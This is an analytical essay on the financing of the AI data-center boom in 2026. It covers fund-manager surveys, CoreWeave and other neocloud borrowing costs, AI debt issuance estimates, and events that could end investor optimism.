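The Fed's 87%, which makes Barclays's 60% look low, counts everyone who named AI, whatever worried them about it. According to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), the main concern in autumn 2025 was that enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices and that a change of mood could cause large losses. Someone with that worry counts toward the Fed's figure even if they have never thought about data-center loans.

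Respondents could also name several risks each. The five leading ones in autumn 2026 drew 63 mentions from 23 people, while the same five drew 31 mentions from 20 people in spring. Geopolitical risk topped the list then, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so some of AI's gain may have come from people who had stopped worrying about something else. The sample is also so small that each person accounts for more than four percentage points. Still, nearly everyone the New York Fed spoke to regarded AI as a danger to the financial system, which makes it less likely that Barclays's result came from clients not knowing that anyone was worried.

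Knab (2026), in *Asset owners have named their biggest risk and bought more of it*, reports that Morningstar, an investment research company, surveyed a much larger group of 500 asset owners with $20 trillion. Asset owners are institutions, such as pension funds, that decide how to divide up their money and often hire outside managers to invest it. Those surveyed ranked AI valuations and market concentration as their top risks, yet they had increased their exposure to the United States.

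The asset owners' answers would show complacency only if they thought American shares paid too little for the risk and bought them anyway. Knab makes the contradiction the main point, and it does look like a clear case of complacency, but people often name something as their biggest risk because they own so much of it. A family with most of its savings in a house will probably call a fall in house prices its greatest financial danger, and it may have good reasons to stay there. American shares also include thousands of companies that have little to do with AI, so more money in the United States need not mean more exposure to data centers.

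### What investors held

Bank of America also asks managers about their portfolios. A manager is overweight in technology if the fund holds more of it than its benchmark, the index that clients use to judge the fund's results. The share of managers who are overweight in technology minus the share who are underweight rose from 30% in September to 37% in October, the highest since August 2020.

This is the best survey evidence for Altmann's complaint. Neocloud shares had been falling since late September and nearly half the managers expected a bubble, yet more of them were betting on technology than at any time in six years. They also held little cash. In August, according to Jones (2026), cash had fallen to 3.5% of assets, the sixth-lowest level since the survey began in 1998, and a net 56% of managers were overweight in shares generally. By October cash had recovered only to 3.9%, still below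 the 4% to 5% that the bank treats as neutral.

Even so, the worried managers and the heavily invested ones may have been different people. For example, if 45% were overweight in technology and 8% underweight, the net figure would be 37%, and the 55% who were not overweight could include everyone who expected a bubble. Managers who expected a bubble in 2027 also had a good reason to own shares in October 2026, since prices rise before a bubble bursts.

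Barclays's October 12 report, as 李 summarizes it, found that institutional investors had been selling semiconductor shares for several months. The bank suggested that some institutions were relying less on continued high growth, which would mean they were not in denial. Sixteen days later, however, Altmann described large investors as people who would not stop the train.

This could be consistent with the record bet on technology. A manager can sell Nvidia and buy Microsoft without reducing a technology holding, or sell some chip shares and still own more than the benchmark. Bank of America counts managers, not dollars, so a small fund that buys can offset a large one that sells. As 李 reports it, Barclays also didn't say how much the institutions had sold, and a very large position cut by a few percent would still be large. Barclays's December 1 report supports that reading. According to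 金融界, Venu Krishna attributed the severity of the November selling to investors' heavy concentration in AI beforehand.

Someone also buys every share that an institution sells. If the buyers were households, the risk moved to people neither bank surveys.

The net share of fund managers overweight in technology then dropped to 12% by November 12, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. But their cash holdings also fell again, to 3.6%, and only 3% of managers expected a recession. According to the French-language summary in Paperjam's *IA*, caution about AI had not yet led them to withdraw from risky assets.

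More than half of the managers in Bank of America's survey expected a hyperscaler to cut its capex, but almost none expected a recession, although AI supplied over a third of American economic growth in 2026. That combination is more worrying than Barclays's 60%. The managers seem to have treated trouble in AI as a problem for one sector, which they could avoid by owning others. They may be right if only one company trims its plans, but if several cut at once, as Rajadhyaksha warned, strong profits elsewhere won't protect the market. Michael Hartnett, the strategist who runs the survey, thought the euphoria was over but that managers were not yet frightened enough for shares to be a bargain.

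Prices can also be a sign of complacency, because they reflect how much return investors accept for taking a risk. The equity risk premium is the extra yearly return that shareholders expect over government bonds. Krishna estimated that Oracle's rose from around 1% to around 4% over about two months. At the start of that period, lenders to Oracle were getting slightly more than two percentage points over government bonds. Shareholders were apparently content with about half as much extra return, even though they get paid after lenders in a bankruptcy.

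The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the equity figure depends on profit forecasts, while a bond's spread is what the company promises to pay, before any defaults. Oracle also borrows more heavily than most of its rivals. Still, this comparison is the clearest sign that some investors were accepting too little compensation for financing risk in early autumn, and unlike the survey result, it doesn't depend on how a question was worded.

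Borrowing can force investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 of its own and borrows $200 to buy $300 of AI shares. If the shares fall 10%, the fund has $270 of shares and $70 of its own money. To return to holding shares worth three times its own money, it must sell $60 of shares while the market is falling. Managers of such funds may understand the danger and plan to sell early, but they can't all do so.

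Official reports suggest that hedge funds had been borrowing heavily for some time. investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights* covers the November 2024 edition, when hedge fund leverage was near its highest since 2013. LongPort describes leverage as still high a year later. These totals cover every kind of trade, including very large ones in government bonds, so they do not show that hedge funds borrowed unusually heavily to buy AI shares.

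### Why managers hold risks they can see

An index fund holds each company in proportion to its market value, whatever the fund's managers think of AI. Semiconductor and hardware companies make up 29% of the S&P 500, so about $29 of every $100 in an S&P 500 fund is invested in them. Someone who buys the fund has chosen to own American shares in general, but may not have made any decision about chips.

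Managers who choose their own shares have more freedom, but clients usually compare them with an index. Suppose a manager sees a 40% chance that chip and hardware shares will lose 40% next year and a 60% chance that they will gain 30%, which gives an expected return of 2%. If the manager expects 6% from everything else, selling the chip and hardware shares is sensible for the client. The table shows what happens if the manager sells all of them and puts the money into the rest of the index.

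| Chip and hardware shares | Chance | Index | Manager's fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 30% | 60% | +13% | +6% | −7 points |
| Lose 40% | 40% | −7% | +6% | +13 points |

The fund beats the index by slightly more than one point a year on average. But it will probably trail by seven points in the first year, and if the odds stay the same, it has a 36% chance of doing so two years in a row. Many clients would leave before the manager turned out to be right.

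A safer choice for the manager is to trim the position from 29% of the fund to 25%. The fund would then lose about one point against the index if chips rise, which clients will forgive, and save less than two points if they crash. A manager who does this can say in a survey that financing is a serious problem, report having sold some chip shares, and still lose heavily when prices fall.

Pressure to stay with the crowd seems to have reached the firms that finance data centers as well. Hoffman (2026), in *AI turns Wall Street into a herd*, argues that Wall Street firms normally succeed by making money differently from everyone else, and that AI is changing this. Her example is a $500 billion financing consortium that Nvidia formed with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, several of which compete for the same clients. A lender can explain a bad loan more easily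 if all its rivals also made it than if they all avoided it.

"Complacency" is a poor word for the manager in the example, who sees the risk clearly and may worry about it. It better describes how the client's money is invested, because the fund holds more chip shares than the manager's forecast justifies. The institutions that set the benchmark have the least excuse, because a pension fund can tell its managers to measure themselves against an index that limits each company's weight, or judge them over five years instead of one. The behavior of Morningstar's asset owners is therefore better evidence about complacency than that of Bank of America's fund managers, even though the asset owners' reasons for buying remain unclear.

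### What the 60% can support

Altmann's two observations imply that many investors saw the problem and stayed bullish. If 60% of a group see financing as a problem and 80% of the same group are bullish, at least 40% are both. The 80% is a guess at what Altmann meant by an overwhelmingly positive answer, and the people he had in mind may not match those who took the survey. But unless the two groups were very different, the overlap was probably still large.

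The investors most open to the charge of complacency are therefore those among the 60% who said financing was a problem but kept positions that made sense only if it wasn't. The word "only" draws attention instead to the 40% who saw no problem. Some of them may have ignored the news, but others may have reasonably judged that Microsoft and Alphabet could manage without the bond market.

The survey is decent evidence that most of the investors Barclays asked had noticed the trouble, which counts against "denial" if the word means failing to see it. But it doesn't show how many investors were complacent. It gives no reason to believe that 40% were, and it can't support a comparison with the Fed's 87%. Barclays could settle much of the question by publishing the survey's date and wording, and how much AI stock and debt each group of respondents owned.

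## Whether borrowing trouble spreads from neoclouds to the largest companies

Microsoft shareholders can ignore AI financing only if the borrowing trouble stays with the neoclouds. By late October, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, would have had to offer about 15% a year to sell new plain bonds, but lenders would still finance some of its data centers at around 7%.

### How a neocloud borrows

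A neocloud usually signs up a customer and then borrows to buy the chips, because the customer pays over several years but the chip maker expects payment on delivery.

CoreWeave's cheaper loans are delayed-draw term loans. Each loan goes to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds the chips for particular customers and collects their payments. The vehicle draws the money in stages as it buys equipment, then repays it in installments. Lenders take their share of the customers' payments before CoreWeave gets anything, and they can seize the chips if the payments stop.

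The loan terms depend on the customer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave* that every such loan in the company's filings relies on specific customer contracts. Under one facility, the company can borrow 90% against one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, but only 75% against another, reportedly with OpenAI.

The chips are weaker security, since they lose value quickly and would be hardest to sell when neoclouds were failing. Some loans rely on them more because they outlast the customer contracts behind them. CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan in August that runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). After those contracts end, repayment depends on renting out used chips at the market price.

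CoreWeave itself promises to repay its unsecured bonds but offers no collateral. Bondholders depend on the cash left after each vehicle pays its own lenders. All three major rating agencies rate CoreWeave below investment grade, which keeps many insurers and pension funds from buying its bonds.

Other neoclouds have had to borrow in unusual ways. According to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), in October Nebius took a 364-day, $3.5 billion loan from Citi that gets more expensive every 90 days, and Crusoe borrowed against gas generators. A company can use a one-year loan to buy chips that take five years to earn back their cost only if it finds a longer loan before the year is over.

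### Why CoreWeave pays both 7% and 15%

In early December CoreWeave completed a six-year, $4.35 billion loan to buy chips for Meta. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the loan. This demand let the banks cut the rate from 3.25 to 3 percentage points above the benchmark, which implies a yield of roughly 7.4%.

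Ehsan (2026) points out in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that Meta is CoreWeave's customer and does not owe the debt. But a contract with such a rich company helps the loan earn an investment-grade rating, so cautious insurers can buy it.

The plain bonds have no such contract behind them. CoreWeave sold some in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bonds below investment grade yielded an average of 8.41% that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

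A bond's yield rises when its price falls. On November 24 a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 dropped to 76.6 cents on the dollar. If the bond pays 9% interest, someone who bought at that price would receive $9 a year for each $76.60 invested, then $100 when the bond matures, a return of roughly 17% a year. CoreWeave's payments on that bond don't change, but the higher yield raises its borrowing costs when it sells another.

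The table shows a year's interest on $1 billion at the rates CoreWeave has faced.

| Type of borrowing | Rate | Yearly interest on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loan backed by a strong customer's contract | 7% | $70 million |
| Average across CoreWeave's debt, end of September | 7.9% | $79 million |
| Plain bonds when sold in June | 9.675% | $97 million |
| Plain bonds in mid-October | 15% | $150 million |
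| Plain bond due in 2031, late November | 18% | $180 million |

The $80 million difference in interest between borrowing at 7% and at 15% can determine whether a data center is worth building. If $1 billion of equipment returns 12% a year, the minimum in Gartner's calculation, it earns $120 million. After interest, the owner makes $50 million at 7% and loses $30 million at 15%.

But CoreWeave doesn't have to borrow the whole amount at 15%. It said the Meta loan would cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. Financing 90% at 7% and the rest at 15% costs 7.8% overall, or $78 million a year on $1 billion. If lenders cover only 75%, as they reportedly did for OpenAI's contracts, the overall cost rises to 9%.

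In *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) write that 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs 7%, which looks too high. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its $1.25 billion of unsecured bonds due in 2032 and the $4.2 billion of convertible notes it issued in the third quarter alone made up nearly 12% of that debt.

Funding the last tenth of each project is still a problem because secured lenders won't provide it. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, does not intend to sell more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 at current yields. Instead, CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Those customers will take on some of the risk that bond investors no longer want.

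CoreWeave's debt is already a strain. Its interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter, about four times its operating income of $207 million. In mid-October, prices for credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a default, implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. By November 24, the implied chance was above 70%.

These odds are inferred from the price of protection against default. One measure put the cost at 13.14% of the insured debt per year. If lenders would lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, that premium covers a default risk of about 22% a year, or around 70% over five years. Sellers also charge extra for taking the risk, especially when they are frightened, so the real odds are probably lower.

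A default would threaten the cheap loans too. Cape Fear Advisors stresses that customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. If CoreWeave ran out of money before finishing a data center for Meta, Meta might owe nothing under the contract that CoreWeave's lenders were relying on. Lenders who charge 7% are therefore assuming that CoreWeave, or a replacement, will keep the machines running.

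### The autumn pullback

Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-center campus became stressed, which usually means they trade at lower prices because investors doubt they will be repaid in full. Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Mills reported these events on October 16, along with heavy selling of CoreWeave's debt and shares. The shares fell 15.5%, then recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company.

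September is normally a busy month for corporate bonds, so the season doesn't explain the drop. The Oracle loans are especially worrying because Oracle is one of the five largest builders. Its difficulties had begun by mid-October, before Altmann warned about neoclouds.

Lending then recovered. Companies worldwide issued $80 billion of AI debt in November, with a few days of the month left, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That was the second-highest monthly total of the year, after $115 billion in June. The two June figures are close, so the September and November figures are probably comparable. If they are, issuance more than tripled in two months.

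Some of November's borrowing had probably been postponed from October. High-yield investors had been waiting for the midterm elections, and Morgan Stanley's Matteo Benedetto expected a rush of borrowing once companies could no longer delay. November's strong total may therefore overstate how willing lenders are to lend.

The recovery also favored some borrowers over others. Investment-grade companies issued most of the year's AI debt, and CoreWeave returned to the market with a loan tied to Meta after ruling out plain bonds. 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's unsecured 2032 bonds still yielded about 16% on December 1, slightly more than in October.

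Lenders placed more than $10 billion of orders for one CoreWeave loan, which they would not have done if they had lost faith in data centers generally. They seem to have kept trusting Meta to pay its bills but stopped trusting neoclouds to cover a shortfall themselves, which is a narrower problem than the one Altmann described.

### How much AI debt companies have issued

Barclays counted $462 billion of AI financing in 2026, while the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion through October. Other totals fall between these two or below both.

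| Who counted, and what | Period in 2026 | Amount | Earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg: bonds from cloud companies and data-center developers | To late October | Nearly $368 billion | Less than a sixth of that in the same period of 2025 |
| Barclays: AI-related financing | To about December 1 | $462 billion | $173 billion in 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs: AI-related bonds and loans | To September | $489 billion | $322 billion in 2025 |
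| A market estimate: global AI-related debt | To late November | $599 billion | $226 billion in 2025 |
| Federal Reserve: debt tied to advanced computing | To October | Over $680 billion | $130 billion in 2023 |

Barclays's total is lower than the Fed's even though it covers a longer period, so timing can't explain the gap. The Fed's total includes public offerings and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately to large institutions, but excludes another class of private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

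The institutions probably differ mainly in how much of a large company's borrowing they attribute to AI. Amazon puts the money from its bonds into the same accounts it uses to pay for warehouses, so an analyst can count all, part or none of a bond as AI borrowing. Estimates of 2026 bond issuance by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle range from $228 billion to $296 billion, even though all five publish financial statements. The Fed's category, "advanced computing", may also be wider than Barclays's "AI".

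Barclays's totals for 2025 and 2026 are each about 77% of the corresponding estimates of $226 billion and $599 billion. The bank may have left out a fairly stable part of the market, such as leveraged loans. Both counts show borrowing in 2026 rising to more than two and a half times its 2025 level, though neither can be checked line by line.

Issuance also differs from the amount companies owe. If Nebius replaces its $3.5 billion bridge loan with a bond of the same size, the two deals add $7 billion to issuance but only $3.5 billion to debt. The Fed estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing is more than $1.1 trillion, including borrowing from earlier years. The $462 billion and $680 billion figures are both reasonable measures of how much new money the boom needed in 2026, but neither measures how much lenders could lose.

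Some of the largest obligations don't count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, describes more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of other promises at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The other promises include take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it goes unused. Adding the $3 trillion to the debt totals would count some money twice, because a neocloud may borrow on the basis of a promise from Meta or Microsoft. The Fed hasn't discounted the future payments, so $1 billion due in 2040 counts as much as $1 billion due next year.

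### How the trouble could reach larger companies

A neocloud orders fewer chips when it can't borrow, and CoreWeave's spending may already be slowing. It spent $14.5 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and $30.65 billion in the first nine months. Its full-year forecast of $37 billion to $39 billion leaves $6 billion to $8 billion for the fourth quarter, about half what it spent in the third. Delivery dates may explain part of the drop, and the figures may not all define spending in exactly the same way.

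Nvidia could absorb the loss of one such customer. CoreWeave's spending forecast for 2026 equals about 5% of the $755 billion that the five largest builders plan to spend. But Barclays expects companies other than hyperscalers to account for as much as 40% of the new capacity opening outside China in 2027. If most of these companies lost access to credit, chip sales could fall well below the forecasts behind Altmann's 75%, unless hyperscalers bought the chips instead.

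Lenders could also spread the trouble. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt funds hold the riskier slices of data-center debt. A fund with losses on CoreWeave may have to sell other bonds to repay its investors, which raises borrowing costs for companies that never did business with CoreWeave. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private-credit funds and utilities involved in the boom.

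That $1 trillion includes loans to both very safe and weak companies, so it is a poor estimate of possible losses. Even if every lender to CoreWeave lost half of what it lent the company, the losses would total about $23 billion, spread over many institutions. The Fed described the banking system as sound. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was more worried that investors don't know who holds the risk and may sell everything when sentiment changes. Financial crises often spread this way, because a lender who can't tell a safe borrower from a dangerous one has good reason to avoid both.

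Credit prices in October suggested that borrowing trouble was spreading from neoclouds to the largest companies. 董静 (2026), in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, relays a Bloomberg report that selling of CoreWeave's bonds set off a chain reaction in credit markets and that protection against default by Meta and Oracle became much more expensive. Investment-grade bonds from data-center developers yielded as much as 7.2%.

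But Meta and Oracle would probably have paid more to borrow even if CoreWeave had been healthy, because they were selling very large amounts of bonds. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of the year, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. Government bond yields were also rising, and high oil prices had made lenders nervous. The timing of the October moves doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

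Borrowing trouble could spread more directly through companies that support their customers. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most data centers use for AI, can guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as collateral. Suppose a chip maker sells $1 billion of chips to a neocloud and promises the lenders that the chips will be worth $400 million in three years. If the neocloud fails and the chips sell for only $250 million, the chip maker owes $150 million. It would have to pay while cheap used chips were competing with its new ones.

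Hyperscalers make similar promises for data centers. Second Order by TKN describes an arrangement in which Google backs the leases of Fluidstack, a neocloud, so that landlords can borrow to build. If Fluidstack can't pay its rent, Google may have to. The Fed thinks such arrangements leave large technology companies with more exposure to weak ones than their balance sheets show.

Many of the same companies also own shares in their customers. When a customer does well, the company gains from both its sales and its stake. Amazon and Alphabet added very large gains on their stakes to their 2026 profits. If a customer fails, the company can lose the orders, write down the stake and pay out on a guarantee. An analyst who adjusts only the sales forecast will miss the write-down and the guarantee payment.

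Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how hard it can be to tell who carries the risk. According to International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026), funds managed by the private-credit firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture behind it, and Meta owns 20%. Each partner agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, and Blue Owl is raising part of its share from bond investors. Those investors bought the debt because of Meta, although a little-known company owes it.

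### Whether hyperscalers could fill the gap

The usual answer to these fears is that hyperscalers would take over a failed neocloud's chips and customers. Meta could buy the chips covered by CoreWeave's new loan for about 3% of its planned 2026 capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion.

Their balance sheets support this argument. In May, analysts at the bond manager PIMCO found that four of the five hyperscalers had barely any debt after subtracting their cash, and that technology was the least indebted sector in the United States. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies' debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) had risen by $323 billion. The extra EBITDA would cover the extra debt in slightly more than a year.

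EBITDA flatters these companies, though, because it leaves out depreciation, one of the largest expenses for a company that must keep replacing its chips.

Forecasts that PIMCO cited put the five companies' capex at nearly $690 billion in 2026, or 94% of their operating cash flow, up from 40% in 2023. These figures imply operating cash flow of about $734 billion. The companies have since raised their spending plans to $755 billion, which would exceed their operating cash flow unless it has beaten the May forecast. 中财网 gives a projected low for free cash flow of minus $200 billion in 2027.

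Hyperscalers would therefore have to raise outside money to take over much of the neoclouds' work, but they can sell shares as well as bonds. Rike and Buchanan report that Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and that Meta planned to issue $95 billion of new stock. The two total $180 billion, nearly as much as the expected shortfall in 2027. Few neoclouds could sell stock on that scale after their share prices had halved.

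Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks credit may determine how fast AI infrastructure is built (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill, 2026). He has a professional interest in that conclusion, but the cash-flow figures support it. Companies that once planned construction around what their engineers wanted must now also consider what investors will pay for their next bond.

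A hyperscaler that buys a bankrupt neocloud's data center will pay what it is worth at the time, which could be well below what the neocloud borrowed to build it. The index's profits might survive the takeover while bondholders took heavy losses. Hyperscalers would also have less reason to buy if demand were weak, since they would have spare capacity of their own. The counterargument is therefore much stronger if neoclouds run short of credit than if they run short of customers.

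### Credit prices at the start of December

In a December 1 Barclays report, Venu Krishna compared what lenders were charging different borrowers after about two months of selling. The figures below come from 金融界's summary, and changes are approximate where the summary gives only a rough starting or ending level.

| Borrower | Spread before the selling | Spread by December 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
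| Oracle, ten-year bonds | Just over 200 basis points | Nearly 370 | About +165 |
| Data-center bonds, investment grade | 213 | 280 | +67 |
| Neocloud bonds, high yield | Under 400 | 530 | More than +130 |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Slightly wider | Small |

Microsoft's spread did not widen with those of other AI builders, so lenders had not come to distrust them all equally. Krishna saw lenders distinguishing between the hyperscalers by how badly capex was straining their balance sheets. That supports Rajadhyaksha's view that rich companies can keep building after lenders turn away from weaker ones.

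Oracle is the exception. Its spread rose by more than the average for neocloud bonds, even though it is a large, long-established company with other businesses. Oracle issued about $25 billion of bonds in 2026, according to 中财网. Issuing the same amount again at a spread 165 basis points wider would cost it roughly $410 million more each year.

Oracle, like CoreWeave, was borrowing heavily to build data centers before its revenue from them arrived, and lenders already doubted the loans on one of its campuses by mid-October. It probably suffered because of this shared weakness more than because trouble spread from the neoclouds. Investors in Microsoft can take some comfort from that, but any hyperscaler that keeps spending more cash than it earns could develop the same weakness.

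The neocloud average spread of 530 basis points also understates how hard it was for the weakest companies to borrow. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds yielded about 16% when ten-year government bonds yielded around 5%, a spread of roughly 1,100 basis points. Other bonds in the group must be much safer to bring the average down to 530, presumably because a strong tenant or guarantor supports them.

Convertible bonds show the damage more clearly. Their value depends partly on the company's credit and partly on how much its shares might rise. For a group Barclays labels HDN, apparently hyperscalers, data centers and neoclouds, the spread on convertibles rose from 611 to 1,091 basis points. That would be consistent with investors becoming much more worried about being repaid. The bonds lost 10.7% in November, about twice the loss of the overall convertible market. The volatility implied by their prices,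 which affects the value of the right to convert them into shares, fell from 60.8% to 49.2%.

Krishna's argument that investors feared debt rather than weak demand relies heavily on neoclouds losing 51% of their market value while their revenue forecasts rose. CoreWeave shows how both can happen. Its contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, and its third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, but it still lost $709 million. Even if a company fulfills every contract, interest payments can leave no profit for shareholders.

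Debt also magnifies changes in the value of a company's shares. CoreWeave's quarterly loss per share implies about 558 million shares, worth around $24 billion at the late-November price of $42.57, or roughly half its debt. If the shares had fallen by the group's 51%, they would have been worth about $48 billion before the fall. The combined value of the shares and debt, with the debt counted at face value, would have dropped from about $95 billion to $71 billion, so a one-quarter fall in the estimated value of the business would have halved the value of the shares.

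So the 51% doesn't rule out worries about demand. Revenue forecasts for the next year or two mostly reflect signed contracts. Investors may expect customers to pay in full through 2029 and then refuse to renew at the same price, which would lower the value of the business today without changing a 2027 forecast. That risk also affects any loan that outlasts the contracts. Krishna's evidence makes financing the more likely immediate cause of the selling, but the revenue fears Gartner expressed could partly explain why lenders wanted higher spreads.

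Microsoft's steady spread also doesn't guarantee that its chip orders will hold up, because the company can make its bonds safer by cutting capex and keeping the cash. That would benefit its lenders, but chip makers would lose orders from one of their biggest customers.

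## What could end the denial phase, and what happened in November 2026

Altmann never said when denial would end, but his warning about neoclouds implies that it could end when an indebted builder's loan comes due and nobody will refinance it. Other people have named four more events that could make investors give up on AI shares. The table sets a test for each event because almost any bad week could be mistaken for one of them. The tests exclude falling share prices, since prices often fall because investors expect an event that never happens.

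| Event | What would count as its arrival |
|---|---|
| A failed refinancing | A large neocloud misses a payment, or its lenders accept less than it owes them |
| Higher interest rates | The Federal Reserve raises rates further than investors expected, and developers cancel projects because of the cost |
| A cut by a hyperscaler | One of the five largest builders lowers its capex forecast for a full year |
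| Weak AI revenue | The leading labs' combined revenue stops growing for two quarters |
| Limits on data-center building | States block so many projects that customers cancel or postpone chip orders |

A failed refinancing would hurt other borrowers because the failed company's lenders would probably sell its chips, and the sale would show other lenders what their own chip collateral was worth. Elon Musk thought this was close. He wrote on October 25 that debt markets had nearly stopped funding companies without much revenue outside AI data centers. EconoTimes' *Nebius, CoreWeave and Iren Fall More Than 4% in Premarket Trade* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that at least 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". Musk had an interest, since his company SpaceX was selling $32 billion of debt a few weeks later. An early test will come around October 2027, when Nebius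 has to repay its 364-day loan from Citi.

A spending cut by a hyperscaler would affect the profit forecast fastest, because chip makers would lose orders within months. Klement described this danger in August, and by November just over half the managers in Bank of America's survey expected at least one such cut. Investors saw an early sign of the effect on October 30, when CoreWeave and Nebius shares fell. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, blamed the falls on surprising signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet. The reaction counts against the idea that hyperscalers would rescue the neoclouds' projects. Microsoft is one of CoreWeave's customers, so if it cut back, CoreWeave could lose both a customer and a possible buyer. The big companies usually give their spending plans for the year with their results in late January and February.

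Gartner worries about weak revenue, and so do fund managers. Amélie Derambure of the French fund manager Amundi said investors wanted to know how strong demand was and how much AI companies could charge, according to Yicai's *AI交易波动再起，美联储会成为压垮科技股的稻草吗？* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). That was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, as Yardeni (2026) noted in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*.

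Two flat months at one lab don't meet the test in the table, because some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to its rivals. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter and growing quickly. But the two companies' combined annualized revenue was only about $118 billion, and Barclays expects revenue across all the labs to be $376 billion in 2027. If OpenAI stays flat, the other labs will have to grow much faster than Barclays forecasts for the whole industry to reach that total.

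### Interest rates and AI shares

According to the *Odd Lots* episode description that Rijo quotes, investors had "an increasing sense that the laws of the economy barely apply to AI". The conversation with Altmann that day was to cover whether AI was immune to interest rates. That afternoon, the Federal Reserve kept its main rate at about 3.9%, after raising it in September for the first time in three years. Two officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, voted for another increase.

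Higher rates can lower a share price even if the company never borrows, because investors can earn more elsewhere. At a required return of 8% a year, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today. Raising the required return to 9% cuts that to $42, a fall of 9%, but takes only 1% off the value of a profit due next year. A neocloud that expects to make its money in the 2030s is therefore much more exposed to higher rates than a chip maker trading at three or four times next year's earnings.

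Borrowers also pay more interest when the Fed raises rates. A quarter-point increase adds $2.5 million a year to the cost of $1 billion of floating-rate debt, which hurts a neocloud but rarely ruins it. For the weakest builders, lenders' fear has mattered far more than monetary policy. Between June and October, lenders raised the yield they wanted on CoreWeave's plain bonds by more than five percentage points, equivalent to 21 quarter-point increases by the Fed.

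The richest builders do seem fairly insensitive to rates. A company that expects 12% a year from a data center, or fears falling behind its rivals, won't cancel it just because government bonds yield 5% instead of 4.5%. Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*, named the AI build-out as one of the inflationary forces that higher rates would not easily curb. If hyperscalers keep buying electrical equipment and hiring builders whatever the Fed does, the Fed may have to raise rates further to slow the rest of the economy, and other borrowers, including neoclouds, would pay those higher rates.

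The November gains in share prices don't show that AI shares are immune to higher interest rates, because investors had expected a December rate increase for weeks and had already priced it in. Only a surprise on rates would test that immunity. EconoTimes' *Tech Shares Lift U.S. Stocks* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.6% on November 11, when futures prices implied a 90% chance of a December increase. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares rose again on December 1, when the odds were nearly the same.

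A surprise on December 4 pointed toward lower rates. American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. Weak employment gives the Fed less reason to raise rates, which should help AI shares, yet they fell heavily that day. The report about OpenAI and bad news from Nvidia probably outweighed the jobs data, but that doesn't show that AI shares are immune to interest rates.

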